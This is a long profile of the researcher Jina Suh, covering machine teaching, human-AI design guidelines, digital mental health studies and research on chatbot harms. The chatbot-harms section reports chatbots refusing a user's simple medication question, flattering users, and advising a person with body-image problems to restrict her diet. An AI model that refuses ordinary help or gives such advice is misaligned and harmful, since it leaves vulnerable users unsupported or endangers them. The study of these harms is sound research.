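# Jina Suh: from Microsoft engineer to researcher on AI and mental health

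## Physics, Xbox and machine teaching, to 2019

Jina Suh is a computer scientist who studies how technology affects people's mental health and how to design it so that it helps. She is a principal researcher in the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School, which she joined after 18 years at Microsoft, according to Rutgers Business School's speaker profile *Jina Suh, PhD*. At Microsoft she worked first on the Xbox game console, then on tools that let people who know little about machine learning build their own models, and then on mental health. Her later research covers care for depression, stress at work, the psychological risks of chatbots, and the strain on people who test AI systems for safety.

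Most of this work took place at Microsoft Research, which is separate from the groups that build the company's products. Suh started there as an engineer, not a researcher. As a research software development engineer (RSDE), she built the software that research projects need. Her field became human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. In a typical HCI study, researchers give people a prototype, record what they do with it and ask them why.

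### From physics to Xbox

Suh studied physics and astronomy as an undergraduate, did research in astrophysics and spent a summer at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Her Microsoft Research staff profile lists bachelor's and master's degrees in physics from Columbia and Harvard. She told an interviewer for Forward Future's *A Day in the Life of a Researcher at Microsoft* that she then began a doctorate in physics and dropped out. In a Microsoft Research (2019) podcast released that October, she said she left because physics felt like "a very abstract contribution" and she wanted to do something that affected people directly.

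She found another option during an internship at Microsoft Research, where she worked on World Wide Telescope, a program for exploring the sky. She had taken only one programming course, an introduction to C, and learned the rest at work. Microsoft hired her as a tester, and she worked her way up to developer during more than seven years in Xbox. Her products there included the Xbox One console and SmartGlass, an app that turns a phone or tablet into a second screen for the console.

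For the Xbox One launch, Suh's team had to finish new software and hardware at once, and she was working nights and weekends with a four-year-old at home. She decided to resign and look after her child full-time. Before telling her manager, she went to give a talk in someone else's place at Grace Hopper, a conference for women in computing. The keynote speaker was Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at Facebook, and Suh read Sandberg's book *Lean In* on the way there. She stayed up all night with it, crying, and concluded that she could not "add to that number of women who gave up". She began to look instead for a job with more meaning and better hours, and somebody mentioned that Microsoft Research hired developers.

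She does not date the move, so its timing has to be inferred from other dates. The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013. Her publication list, dblp's *Jina Suh*, begins with a September 2014 paper written with Patrice Simard, whose group she joined at Microsoft Research, so she probably changed jobs in late 2013 or in 2014. She was still at Microsoft in the Forward Future interview, which a companion page, Forward Future's *Jina Suh*, dates to 30 September 2025. Eighteen years at the company suggests a start in about 2007, which also fits seven years in Xbox.

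Suh's Rutgers profile lists machine learning platforms in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, between Xbox and her mental health research. Neither the podcast nor her Microsoft Research profile mentions a job in Azure, and in the podcast she describes moving straight from Xbox to Microsoft Research. The Azure entry most likely refers to tools she built in Simard's group, but it could be a separate job she didn't mention elsewhere.

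Simard's Machine Teaching group attracted her because it studied the people who work with machine learning systems. Around the same time, she started a part-time master's degree in Human Centered Design and Engineering at the University of Washington. She first helped build the group's software, then built prototypes for user studies, helped run the studies, and eventually designed them herself. She was still an RSDE in October 2019, by then in a different group.

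### Machine teaching

The group published its programme in 2017 in *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues), with Suh as the eighth of eleven authors. The paper splits the work of building a model between an algorithm that learns from examples and a teacher, the person who passes knowledge to the algorithm. It defines machine learning research as improving the algorithm, and machine teaching research as making the teacher more productive.

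They complained about how product groups build classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, such as web pages with and without recipes. The person who wants the classifier writes labelling instructions, and outside workers then mark perhaps 50,000 examples as recipe or not. Often the instructions turn out to be wrong and the labelling starts again. A machine learning expert picks the algorithm, and engineers adjust the features, the measurable properties it uses, such as whether the word "recipe" appears. One round takes weeks. When the model breaks months later, the people who built it may have left, and nobody knows how they collected the data.

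Teachers also change their minds about what a concept includes. Someone building a classifier for gardening pages may first count botanical gardens as gardening, then decide against it and have to find and relabel every such page. If the teacher had made "botanical gardens" a sub-concept from the start, a single change would relabel them all. The extra category would save the teacher hours, even though it doesn't improve the algorithm.

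Simard and colleagues took this habit of breaking problems into parts from programming. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris, and whether they could do it in a month. Everyone answered yes to the first question, and the least confident answer to the second was "I think so". They asked a handful of machine learning experts the same two questions about teaching a computer to recognise kitchen utensils, and most hedged. They attributed the difference to engineers having learned to divide a large problem into pieces they can finish and test. This is an anecdote, and the two tasks may simply differ in difficulty, but it illustrates the group's goal of making teaching a skill that people with knowledge of some subject could learn. There were tens of millions of such people, but only tens of thousands of machine learning experts.

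The paper is a position paper with no experiment. It concedes that an expert who tunes the algorithm by hand will always get better performance, and that machine teaching is unnecessary where labelled data is abundant, as in speech recognition. It does not settle how a teacher finds the model's mistakes. Other researchers continued to work on such systems. Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022), in *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching*, still found little discussion of how to design them in general, and reported preliminary experiments in which their own system reduced teaching time and errors. The 2017 vision of millions of separately taught models is less relevant now that a general-purpose language model can do many of these sorting jobs from a written instruction.

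### How many examples a teacher needs

A year before the position paper, Suh was first author of a study that quantified the value of a good teacher. The basic idea can be shown on a line from 0 to 1, where everything below some cut-off is a "no" and everything above it is a "yes". In this example, the true cut-off is 0.62, and the computer has to find it to within 0.01.

If the points are chosen at random, the computer needs on the order of 100 labels, because the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" shrinks only in proportion to the number of points. It needs far fewer if it chooses the points itself, which is called active learning. It starts at 0.5, gets a "no", tries 0.75, gets a "yes", and halves the remaining stretch each time. Seven questions leave a stretch 1/128 long, under 1%. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, 0.61 labelled "no" and 0.63 labelled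 "yes", because every cut-off that fits both is within 0.01 of the true one. For a precision of 0.1%, random points require roughly 1,000 labels and active learning roughly 10, while the teacher still needs two.

To reach an error of ε, a learner needs about 1/ε examples if they are chosen at random and about log₂(1/ε) with active learning, while a teacher needs only two for this task, whatever the error. But real people may teach badly. Someone who offers only "yes" examples, such as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, leaves every cut-off between 0 and 0.7 possible, and can keep giving such examples forever.

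In *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) proposed that the person first give up to as many examples as an ideal teacher would need, here two, and that the computer then ask for labels until it has identified the concept. An ideal teacher's two examples are enough, while two useless examples bring the total to nine because the computer still needs seven more labels. The total can never exceed twice the number of labels that active learning needs alone, because the labeled examples from a finished active learning run are themselves a set that teaches the concept, so the smallest such set cannot be larger.

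A mediocre teacher can help a great deal when the "yes" region is small. If the region is an interval covering 2% of the line, the computer may need up to 100 questions to find a point inside it, and then only about 15 more to locate both edges to within 1%. One "yes" example from a person makes the initial search unnecessary.

The experiments used 481 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had to teach a robot which car prices they would accept, either up to $19,000 or between $1,260 and $1,360, and the researchers compared three arrangements. These are the results for people who got no advice on how to teach:

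| | Price limit | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest examples that suffice | 2 | 4 |
| Labels when the computer asks | 14 | 26 |
| Average labels when the person starts and the computer finishes | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| People who stopped too early when teaching alone | 39.5% | 59.5% |

Sharing the work halved the number of labels and let the robot learn the answer even with the many people who would otherwise have stopped too soon. Advice also helped. More people taught perfectly after seeing good examples for a different price, and even more did after a step-by-step explanation.

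The slides for the conference talk by Zhu, Suh and Amershi (2016) contain a blunt message: "Do not run active learning. We have a better procedure". The procedure does need fewer labels, but the number of labels is a poor measure of effort, as Suh and her co-authors say themselves. On the price-range task, people gave 17.3 labels a minute when the computer chose the examples and 2.8 when they had to think of examples themselves, but the whole task took about a minute either way. The analysis also excluded 59 people who had labelled something wrongly, because the theory assumes correct labels, but real teachers make such mistakes.

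### AnchorViz

It is even harder to think of useful examples when the items are web pages and the teacher does not know what the classifier has missed. In the 2019 podcast, Suh criticised machine learning research for treating people as "mindless label generating oracles". AnchorViz, a tool from the same group, gives people a more active role. It addresses how a teacher finds a model's mistakes, a question the position paper left open.

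In *AnchorViz*, Chen, Suh and colleagues (2018) focused on an error they call feature blindness, in which a classifier mislabels a page because it has no feature for the concept involved. Active learning is bad at finding these errors because it usually picks the items the model is least certain about, and a model that lacks a feature can be confident and wrong.

AnchorViz shows the pages as dots inside a circle. The user drags a few example pages to the rim to form an "anchor", say for restaurant menus, and pages with similar wording move towards it. Each dot's colour shows how the classifier labels that page. A food blogger who wants only recipes expects every page near the menu anchor to be labelled "no", so a "yes" there stands out. When she opens it, she may find a caterer's website, a kind of page she hadn't considered. She labels it, makes a catering anchor and looks for more.

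For the test, the researchers built a classifier for cooking pages and removed most of its features. It classified all of its training pages correctly but only 75.8% of new ones. Sixteen employees of a large software company then had 20 minutes each to find mistakes, and found 40.9 on average. Fifteen of the 16 found feature blindness errors at a higher rate than any automatic method. One such method picked the pages the classifier was least sure about; 47.8% of its picks were errors, but only 8.7% were feature blindness errors.

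It is less clear whether this produces better classifiers. When the researchers retrained the model on what each participant had found, all 16 participants beat uncertainty sampling, which picks uncertain items, but only three beat random picking. No one did the same task without anchors, so the study cannot separate the effect of the display from the effect of having a person look. The team had planned a controlled comparison but dropped it when the first four participants took too long to learn the tool. A longer article, *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019), added a second study. It reported that early in training, people using the tool needed fewer labels to build classifiers about as good as those built with keyword search and uncertainty sampling.

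### Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction

Suh's last major project of this period moved from people who build models to people who use the products. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, wanted one usable list of design advice in place of recommendations scattered over 20 years of papers and company documents. Suh is the seventh of 13 authors. (The dblp list confirms her as a co-author of this paper and of the machine teaching, label-complexity and AnchorViz papers.)

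The team collected 168 candidate recommendations, grouped them into 35 ideas and threw out those that were too vague ("build trust"), too narrow or not specific to AI, leaving 20. Eleven team members tested these on 13 products, then merged, split and dropped some, which brought the list to 18. Next, 49 people with experience in HCI each took a feature of a popular product, such as route planning in a navigation app, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. After a final round of rewording, experts checked the revised text.

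The guidelines are short. Under one, designers should make clear how well the system does its job, so that people know how often to expect mistakes. Under two others, they should make the system easy to correct when it is wrong and have it explain why it acted as it did. The 49 evaluators made 785 usable judgements across 20 products, finding a guideline followed in 313 cases and broken in 277. The guideline on explanations was among those products broke most often. One evaluator complained that a navigation app always called its route the best without giving the criteria.

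The guidelines on social norms and social bias caused the most trouble. One evaluator saw nothing in a voice assistant that could reinforce a bias, while another objected that the same product's default female voice fits the stereotype of the secretary. Amershi and colleagues concluded that such checks may need a more diverse group of evaluators.

Amershi and colleagues received an honourable mention at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Microsoft now publishes the list on a page called *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, with a workbook and a library of design patterns. The study is good evidence that designers can recognise the guidelines in many kinds of product, but it did not test whether people are better off with products that follow them.

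## The Human Understanding and Empathy group and the doctorate, to 2022

By October 2019 Suh had left machine teaching for the Human Understanding and Empathy group (HUE), which Mary Czerwinski managed. According to Microsoft Research's *HUE* (2019), the group aims to invent technologies that promote "emotional resilience and well-being". Its researchers look for ways to detect stress from signals such as breathing and heart rate, identify its cause, and offer help suited to the person. They also study when it is appropriate for software to read people's emotions.

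In the 2019 Microsoft Research podcast, Suh said she thought computers could help people see patterns in their feelings. People show what they feel through their faces, voices and posture, but nobody can keep track of all these signs, and by evening people may not remember which meeting upset them. A computer could keep that record. HUE had no clinical psychologists, so it worked with outside ones. For Pocket Skills, an app based on dialectical behaviour therapy, Czerwinski brought in Marsha Linehan, who had created the therapy.

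Suh was still an engineer when Czerwinski took her on, and she said she "would not be a researcher had it not been for Mary". She told Forward Future that not having a PhD seemed to keep her out of research discussions, and that Czerwinski encouraged her to pursue one at the University of Washington while keeping her job. Suh felt very guilty about asking to work part-time in the first year, when she had the most courses. Czerwinski told her it was an investment that would benefit Microsoft in five or six years, when she graduated. Czerwinski also pushed for Suh's title to change from RSDE to researcher before she finished the degree, and urged her to commit fully to mental health.

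James Fogarty and Tim Althoff advised Suh's doctorate, according to her Microsoft Research profile, although some sources name only Althoff. Fogarty co-wrote her study of cancer patients, and Althoff co-wrote her studies of web searches. The university dates the thesis to 2022.

Suh wrote in her thesis, *Human-Centered and Computational Understanding for the Design and Adaptation of Mental Health*, that as many as one in five Americans has a diagnosable mental health disorder, but that people who are ill or short of money often cannot put their mental health first. Studies have shown that many psychosocial treatments, such as talking therapies, work, and there are plenty of apps. Suh argued that people's other daily demands keep them from using these, so designers should adapt a proven treatment to the setting where people will use it. They should identify the obstacles, choose the parts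 of the treatment that technology can change, and try the new version in real life.

She measured success mainly by engagement, meaning whether people took part in the treatment. People can't benefit from a treatment they skip, but they can take part in one without getting better. Both systems she helped build had this problem.

### Cancer and depression

*Parallel Journeys of Patients with Cancer and Depression* (Suh, Williams and colleagues, 2020) cites figures showing that up to 24% of cancer patients have depression and that 73% of those patients get no potentially effective treatment for it. One proven remedy is collaborative care, which puts mental health treatment inside the cancer clinic. A screening questionnaire identifies patients who may be depressed. A care manager, usually a social worker, assesses them and gives them a short course of therapy. The care manager also has them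 repeat the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and keeps the scores in a registry of all patients in care. A psychiatrist reviews the cases with the care manager and recommends changes, such as medication, for patients who aren't improving. The oncologist remains in charge of each patient's overall care.

The therapy is often behavioural activation. Depressed people tend to withdraw from friends and give up things they enjoy, which makes them more depressed. To break this cycle, the care manager asks what matters to the patient and helps her schedule small activities that fit, such as a walk or a call to a friend. The care manager also has her note how the activities affect her mood.

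Trials had shown that collaborative care works, but clinics had trouble delivering it. To find out why, Suh and her co-authors visited three cancer centres, two urban and one rural. Only one had the full system in place. They interviewed 29 people: 11 patients, nine social workers and psychologists, six doctors and three administrators. They also shadowed eight of the social workers and psychologists and watched their sessions with 26 patients.

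The researchers tried to place every problem on a single timeline of depression care but couldn't, because cancer patients with depression go through two courses of treatment at once, and many problems come from one interfering with the other. Drugs for depression can interfere with cancer treatment, so the psychiatrist and the oncologist have to coordinate. Patients who feel sick from chemotherapy cancel their therapy sessions. One patient became so anxious about infusions that she could continue only with a mental health worker beside her. The researchers called their account of the two treatments the parallel journeys framework, and suggested that designers compare the treatments side by side to find where they conflict.

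Suh described more mundane obstacles in the podcast. Questionnaires took up ten minutes of a 30-minute session. Patients could have filled them in in the waiting room, but many were at the clinic almost daily and just wanted to go home. The clinics could not bill for social work, so social workers had no formal scheduling system and their patients got no printed summary after a visit. What patients had agreed to do ended up on a sticky note or was forgotten.

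The study was good at finding such problems, but it can't show how common they are. It probably also missed some of the worst ones, because social workers and psychologists chose the interviewed patients from those in their care, which left out people who had dropped out of treatment or never started.

The podcast's host, Gretchen Huizinga, asked whether a depressed patient would ignore a phone, and whether machines were taking over from people. Suh replied that the aim was to connect patients with their carers, not to replace the carers. If software took over some of the paperwork, a social worker would have time to ring a patient and ask how she was. Suh would therefore judge a system by how often patients took part in their care and engaged with the social worker, rather than by how often they used the system.

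Huizinga also raised privacy. Suh said nobody would be forced to use the technology: "if you're not comfortable, don't do it". She added that patients may not know which data would help them, so the therapist has to explain the clinical reason for collecting it and agree with them on a limit. This is a reasonable answer for a clinic, where the data serves the patient's own treatment, but it is less reassuring if the patient finds it hard to say no to the person who also helps her with housing and money.

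The team then built a system called SCOPE. Mittal, Jones and colleagues (2025) described it in *SCOPE* after it had been used for two years in six cancer clinics. Suh is the fourth of 13 authors. Patients use a phone app to schedule activities, rate their mood from 0 to 10 and answer the questionnaires at home. Their answers appear immediately in the care manager's registry. The researchers held 26 interviews while designing the system and 19 with people who had used it in real care.

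Many of those users liked it. One patient had felt that she was failing her family and that "everything was horrible". After listing her values and activities, she saw that she was looking after things at home as well as she could. Care managers and patients spent less of each session trying to remember what had happened since the last one.

Care managers had asked the designers to leave out messaging because they did not want another inbox to watch, but patients began writing messages in the notes field of the mood log. Some expected an immediate answer. This was dangerous for anyone in crisis, so the team changed the app to warn that an entry might not be read straight away. Care managers also had to type the same information into both SCOPE and the hospital's records. One said that her sickest patients, who were in and out of hospital, "just weren't getting on it". In her thesis, Suh was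 most concerned about patients like these, who have little energy to spare.

A randomised trial of 297 people in active cancer treatment compared ordinary collaborative care with collaborative care plus SCOPE. Jesse Fann, a psychiatrist who worked on both the 2020 study and SCOPE, reported the results in CancerNetwork's *The Intersection of Technology and Psycho-Oncology Care* (2026). On average, both groups improved in depression, anxiety and quality of life, with no significant difference between them. Fann's team had not yet checked whether some patients, such as those with advanced cancer or little social support, gained more than others.

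This result is disappointing for the technology, though not for collaborative care. It is consistent with the interviews, because those were with people who had used SCOPE a good deal, and a patient can find an app helpful without recovering faster. The comparison was also demanding, because the other group was getting a treatment that works. The same care managers treated patients in both groups, so habits they picked up from SCOPE may have helped patients who didn't have it. Even so, the trial gives no reason yet to expect that adding an app like this to good collaborative care will reduce depression further.

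### What people searched for in the pandemic

For the second setting, Suh moved from 29 interviews to billions of web searches. With Eric Horvitz and Ryen White of Microsoft Research and her adviser Althoff, she studied how COVID-19 had changed what people in the United States needed beyond medical care. They used data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, because surveys are slow and expensive and Bing was already recording what people looked for.

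*Population-Scale Study of Human Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), by Suh, Horvitz and colleagues, analysed more than 35 billion searches from the first seven months of 2019 and of 2020. The searches came from 36,667 ZIP codes, 86% of the national total. The researchers sorted the searches into 79 topics within five categories based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs: physiological needs, safety, love and belonging, cognitive needs and self-actualisation. They presented the paper at a conference in 2021.

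The researchers wrote rules that classified searches by their words and the page the person clicked on. A search for "bandages" followed by a click on Amazon counted as an attempt to buy something for a physiological need. "I feel depressed" counted under love and belonging, which included emotional health. About 9% of searches matched a rule. The researchers checked a sample against human labels and, after correcting clear mistakes in those labels, found that 97% of the matches were right.

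Searches also change with the seasons, so the researchers compared each change in 2020 with the change between the same dates in 2019. If E is a need's share of all searches, the change is

C = log₂(E after ÷ E before, in 2020) − log₂(E after ÷ E before, in 2019).

Suppose grocery searches rose from 1% to 4% of all searches between January and April 2020, and from 1% to 2% between the same months of 2019. The first logarithm is 2 and the second is 1, so C is 1, which means grocery searches grew twice as much as they normally would.

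Attempts to buy toilet paper peaked on 16 March 2020, when they had increased by 127 times the baseline. Searches about stimulus payments and loans rose by 286 times in April, just after the first cheques arrived. Searches for wedding purchases fell by 64% over the first four weeks, and people also searched less for degrees, jobs and life goals.

The paper's abstract slightly oversimplifies the results by describing a rise in basic needs and a decline in higher aspirations. Several hopeful topics declined, but the two categories they mostly belonged to, cognitive needs and self-actualisation, both rose overall. Schools had moved online, and people stuck at home took up cooking and games.

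The researchers also compared the 38 states for which they had start and end dates for stay-at-home orders. States with longer orders tended to have larger increases in searches expressing distress (a correlation of 0.42). In July, such searches were 27% above their earlier level in Oregon, where the order lasted 88 days, and 33% below it in Mississippi, where the order lasted 24 days. But states with longer orders also differed in other ways, including how badly the virus had hit them, so the correlation doesn't show that the orders caused the distress.

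Searches about domestic violence fell by about 37% after the pandemic began and then settled at about 16% below normal. This doesn't necessarily mean that violence fell, because a victim shut in with an abuser may be unable to search safely, and calls to national hotlines also dropped in March. Search data alone can't show whether searches changed because people's needs changed, because they moved a task online or because somebody was watching them.

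Search data is more useful when it can be compared with another source. Searches about unemployment closely tracked official benefit claims, but from April they stayed about 25% higher. The researchers suggested that some people were searching for help because they were confused by the rules or had been turned down. Claims data would not include people who never managed to file.

Suh, Horvitz and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate impacts on online information access during the Covid-19 pandemic*, then asked who was making the searches. The paper, published in Nature Communications, used 55 billion searches from 25,150 ZIP codes. To study income, for example, the researchers matched poorer ZIP codes with richer ones that were similar in education, race, internet access and other respects, and compared how much their searches had changed. They illustrated the gaps with these monthly figures:

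| Type of search | Before | During the pandemic | Same period, in a similar ZIP code with the characteristic named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health conditions | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 (lower income) |
| Clicks on free learning sites | 100 | 500 | 300 (lower income, or more Hispanic residents) |
| Financial assistance | 100 | 16,700 | 11,600 (more Black residents) |

Unemployment searches, by contrast, rose by about 3,000% in ZIP codes with more Black residents and by about 1,400% in the others. Visits to state unemployment sites surged again in August 2020, after extra federal benefits had expired, but the claims data had no such surge. The increase in visits was largest from areas with more Black or Hispanic residents.

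The gap in health searches worried the researchers because poorer areas had more illness and should have needed more information. But the gap is in relative changes, and part of it may arise because poorer areas already made slightly more health searches before the pandemic. For example, a rise from 0.25% of searches to 3% is twelvefold, while a rise from 0.3% to 3% is only tenfold.

The results also describe ZIP codes rather than individuals, so the people searching from a poor area may be its richer residents. The researchers noted that search users tend to be whiter, richer and older than the population. Bing handled only about 27% of US searches, although its trends closely matched Google's. People who never go online don't appear in the data. Even where the gap is real, the data don't show whether someone didn't know how to find a free maths course or had no time to take it.

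### Stress at work

The third setting was the office, where Suh and her colleagues could build a treatment into software that people already had open. They tested just-in-time interventions, short exercises offered when a person seems to need them. In the 2019 podcast, Suh had warned that if a device tells someone with a temper that he is about to lose it, he will only get angrier. Earlier studies had found that people who like to be in control were less willing to accept such prompts.

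The trial appeared in 2022 as *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems*. dblp lists Esther Howe, a psychology researcher, as first author, Suh as second and Czerwinski as last. The trial examined the type and timing of exercises, and compared a baseline arrangement with prompts sent when the system detected stress. In *Toward Tailoring Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention Systems for Workplace Stress Reduction*, Suh, Howe and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 43 people who had received those prompts, to see when the prompts had worked and for whom. All 43 were from one large technology company.

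The participants used the system for four weeks and rated their stress five times a day. Software on their computers also calculated a stress score from emails received, meetings that day, how much of the day had passed, facial expressions and heart rate. The first week established what was normal for each person. After that, when the system classified someone's stress as above normal, a chatbot suggested an exercise, at most four times a day and at least two hours apart.

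Participants could do the exercise, ignore it or postpone it. Those who accepted chose between taking their mind off work, feeling calm, and thinking through what was causing the stress, and the system picked an exercise of that kind at random. Each exercise took less than five minutes and came from an established talking therapy. Participants rated their stress before and after.

Participants completed 563 of the 1,585 exercises offered, or 36%. Each additional meeting around the time of the prompt cut the odds of completing the exercise by 38%. The odds were 77% higher when people had postponed an exercise to a time they chose than when the system had timed the prompt. This fits Suh's view that people want control, though those who postponed an exercise were probably already keener to do it.

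Completing an exercise often made no difference to stress. People rated their stress before and after 521 exercises, and reported less stress after 150 of them. They also did not always benefit from the exercises they liked. Women's odds of liking an exercise were two and a half times men's, but their odds of reporting less stress afterwards were 59% lower. People chose calming exercises most often, 338 times out of 650, but these were significantly less likely to reduce stress. A system that learned only from clicks and ratings of the exercises would keep recommending calming ones. Suh and her co-authors therefore advised designers to watch for groups of people who use a system without benefiting.

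The finding about meetings is solid enough to act on, but the differences between people need a larger study, because there were only 14 women and the researchers tested 27 factors. The participants were not very stressed at the start, which left little room for improvement. They also tended to do the exercises when their stress was above average, and it might have fallen within a few minutes without the exercises.

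## From workplace well-being to the psychological risks of chatbots, 2022 to 2025

By August 2023 Suh was a principal researcher in HUE, and her main interest had moved from clinics to mental health at work. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Collaborators* (2023), she said that "helping individuals can only go so far", because the way an organisation works can keep people from looking after themselves. She added that she should have seen this from earlier research but had ignored it. For example, meetings had made people less likely to finish her stress exercises, and employees often can't cancel meetings.

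Managers often can, so Suh turned to them. She said they sometimes decide on a hunch about things that affect a whole team's well-being, or don't decide at all. She worked with Shamsi Iqbal, who had spent 13 years at Microsoft Research before moving to Viva Insights, a Microsoft product that gives employees and managers data about how they work. They hoped such data could make managers less uncertain. Pranav Khadpe, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the project as an intern.

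### What line managers wanted

In *DISCERN*, Khadpe, Le and colleagues (2024) studied 59 first-level managers at a large technology company, 57 of whom answered a survey about how they make decisions. Of those 57, 65% used informal conversations as a source of information and only 5% used workplace analytics, although every employee had access to Viva Insights.

The researchers then showed 11 of the managers sketches of three possible tools. One would send short surveys to the team, another would have the manager put numbers on competing goals, and the last would simulate team members' opinions. The managers didn't want the surveys, even though the most common request in the questionnaire had been for faster feedback from the team. In a conversation they could tell how confident or flexible someone was, and they thought people who filled in a form would not feel heard. Eight of the 11 disliked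 the numbers. Managers also worried that publishing exact priorities would make the team think about who stood to lose.

DISCERN, the prototype that came out of this, is an extension for Microsoft Excel. A manager draws a decision as a tree and attaches data to each branch. Someone assigning projects could have one branch for experience and another for workload, with notes from conversations under each. Four managers tried it in role-played team meetings, which explored how they would use it but didn't test whether it improved their decisions. The managers mostly wanted a place to keep and organise what people had told them, which is more modest than the data-driven support Suh and Iqbal had described in the podcast.

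Suh also worked on IMBUE, a 2024 system that uses a language model to coach people for difficult conversations. Like DISCERN, it prepares them to talk to another person. But many people were already talking about their problems with general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed for that purpose. Suh's next papers examined what happened to these people.

### A taxonomy of psychological risks

Researchers had already published several lists of AI risks, mostly compiled from earlier literature, with psychological harm as one heading among many. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) started from people's own accounts instead. Mohit Chandra and Suchismita Naik did the work as interns at Microsoft Research. Chandra and Suh were the corresponding authors, and Suh's Microsoft colleagues on the paper included Denae Ford, Gonzalo Ramos, Javier Hernandez and Ebele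 Okoli. They presented it in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

The team surveyed 283 people between July and September 2024, nearly all of them through UserTesting, a product-feedback platform. To qualify, respondents needed lived experience of a mental health problem and a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. For each incident, they described their situation, what the chatbot did, how it affected them and how long the effect lasted. After discarding a few unusable answers, the researchers had 290 incidents from 279 people. ChatGPT was involved in 70% of the incidents, and people were most often using the chatbot to get advice.

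Four of the researchers sorted the answers into categories and arranged these in three parts:

| Part | Categories | Groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | 19 | Harmful content; manipulation; breaches of trust and safety; poor delivery | Flattery, refusing to help, unrealistic cheerfulness |
| Psychological impact | 21 | Relationship with AI; behaviour; emotions; psychological safety; mental health; identity | Over-reliance, social withdrawal, feeling unsupported |
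| The user's context | 15 | Background; psychological state; purpose and setting | Past trauma, expectations of AI, loneliness |

One respondent, P43, struggled with anxiety and asked a chatbot for help. The chatbot refused and recommended seeing a doctor, a behaviour the taxonomy calls "denial of service". P43 said the refusal made the anxiety worse, and that the chatbot "wouldn't even answer a simple question about my meds". The researchers classified the impact as "violated expectations", which covers the frustration and anxiety people feel when an AI doesn't do what they had hoped. The relevant contexts are P43's existing condition and the purpose of the conversation, getting mental health advice.

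By P43's account, the chatbot's advice to ask a doctor about medication did harm because P43 was already anxious and had hoped for an answer. The advice is sensible, so a developer who looked only at the reply would probably see nothing wrong with it. This is the main argument for recording context separately.

The researchers made the same point with short fictional stories that combine several people's answers. In two of them, a chatbot gives harmful advice. It tells John, who has just argued with his sister, to express his anger more directly, and he stops trusting it. It tells Leah, who has long struggled with her body image, to restrict her diet, and she sinks further into despair. One real respondent reported that a chatbot had encouraged someone with an eating disorder to eat even less, and that following the advice led to self-harm.

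The survey can't show how common such harm is, because everyone in it had already had a bad experience. The researchers asked respondents how often they thought these effects occurred in the general population, but the answers are guesses. The 70% for ChatGPT may mean only that more people use ChatGPT.

The survey also cannot show whether the chatbot caused respondents to feel worse. Many were anxious or low when they opened it, and some might have felt worse an hour later anyway. To test for cause, researchers would have to compare similar people who got different replies, or compare chatbot users with similar people who spent the time doing something else.

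Chandra and colleagues also acknowledge that they had few workshop participants, left out physical and financial harm, and might have heard different things from people without mental health conditions. They don't list the question of cause among the limitations, and they write of impacts "caused by AI". They say that the impact was severe in more than half of the responses, which is a generous reading of their data. Respondents said that 130 of the 290 incidents interfered with daily activities, but put only 19 in the two worst categories. The researchers argue that frequency alone is too simple a measure, because mild effects such as over-reliance can build up into serious ones. That is plausible, though a developer with limited time still needs to know which harms are common. The taxonomy is most useful as a list of things to test for.

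The researchers took their categories to seven members of an advisory board on technology and mental health, all with lived experience. In three one-hour workshops, the members checked the categories, picked the most worrying combinations and suggested remedies. In the last workshop, they used a flow chart about Alex, a fictional man with anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, whose evening goes differently depending on the chatbot's replies. They marked where the chatbot did something it should never do and where it or Alex could have done better.

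They wanted chatbots to acknowledge a person's feelings and ask questions before offering solutions, to be clear about their limits, and to suggest help that the person can actually get. In one branch of the story, the chatbot recommends therapy, which Alex can't afford, and he feels more hopeless.

One participant wanted filters that would stop chatbots from answering any medical questions. Such a filter would have given P43 the same upsetting refusal. Chandra and colleagues recognise but do not resolve the dilemma that an answer may do harm, while a refusal may add to the stigma and barriers that keep people from getting help.

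### Measuring empathy

If chatbots should respond with empathy, developers need some way to tell whether they do. In many earlier data sets, outside raters had judged this from transcripts. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, asked the people who were having the conversations. Mary Czerwinski, Ramos and Hernandez were among the co-authors. They set aside the question of whether an AI can feel anything and measured only what a user can observe, which they divided into seven dimensions:

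| Dimension | What the user judges | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Does it recognise my feelings? | Good: it named the pressure on someone supporting a family |
| Cognitive understanding | Does it grasp my goals and point of view? | Poor: it took four rounds of feedback to produce a detailed training plan |
| Response appropriateness | Does it adapt, and know when to give advice? | Poor: it pushed one solution at someone upset about a boss |
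| Prosocial expression | Does it show concern and a wish to help? | Good: it encouraged someone to keep going |
| Interest | Is it curious and attentive? | Good: it asked to see a list of priorities before summarising them |
| Contextual understanding | Does it consider my circumstances? | Poor: it gave generic tips to someone describing sadness |
| Relational continuity | Does it remember and use what I said before? | Good: it recalled that someone had cut a dog's walks short |

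The participants worked at a large technology company. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of four chatbots: GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic, Llama 2, or GPT-3.5 with prompts to keep track of what the user wanted. For about four weeks, people used their chatbot whenever they needed help with something real, such as a work assignment or a family conflict. Before each conversation, they said how much empathy they wanted. Afterwards, they rated each of the chatbot's replies on all seven dimensions, from very poor to very good, or marked empathy as irrelevant. They then rated the whole conversation. In all, 109 people finished the study, with 695 conversations.

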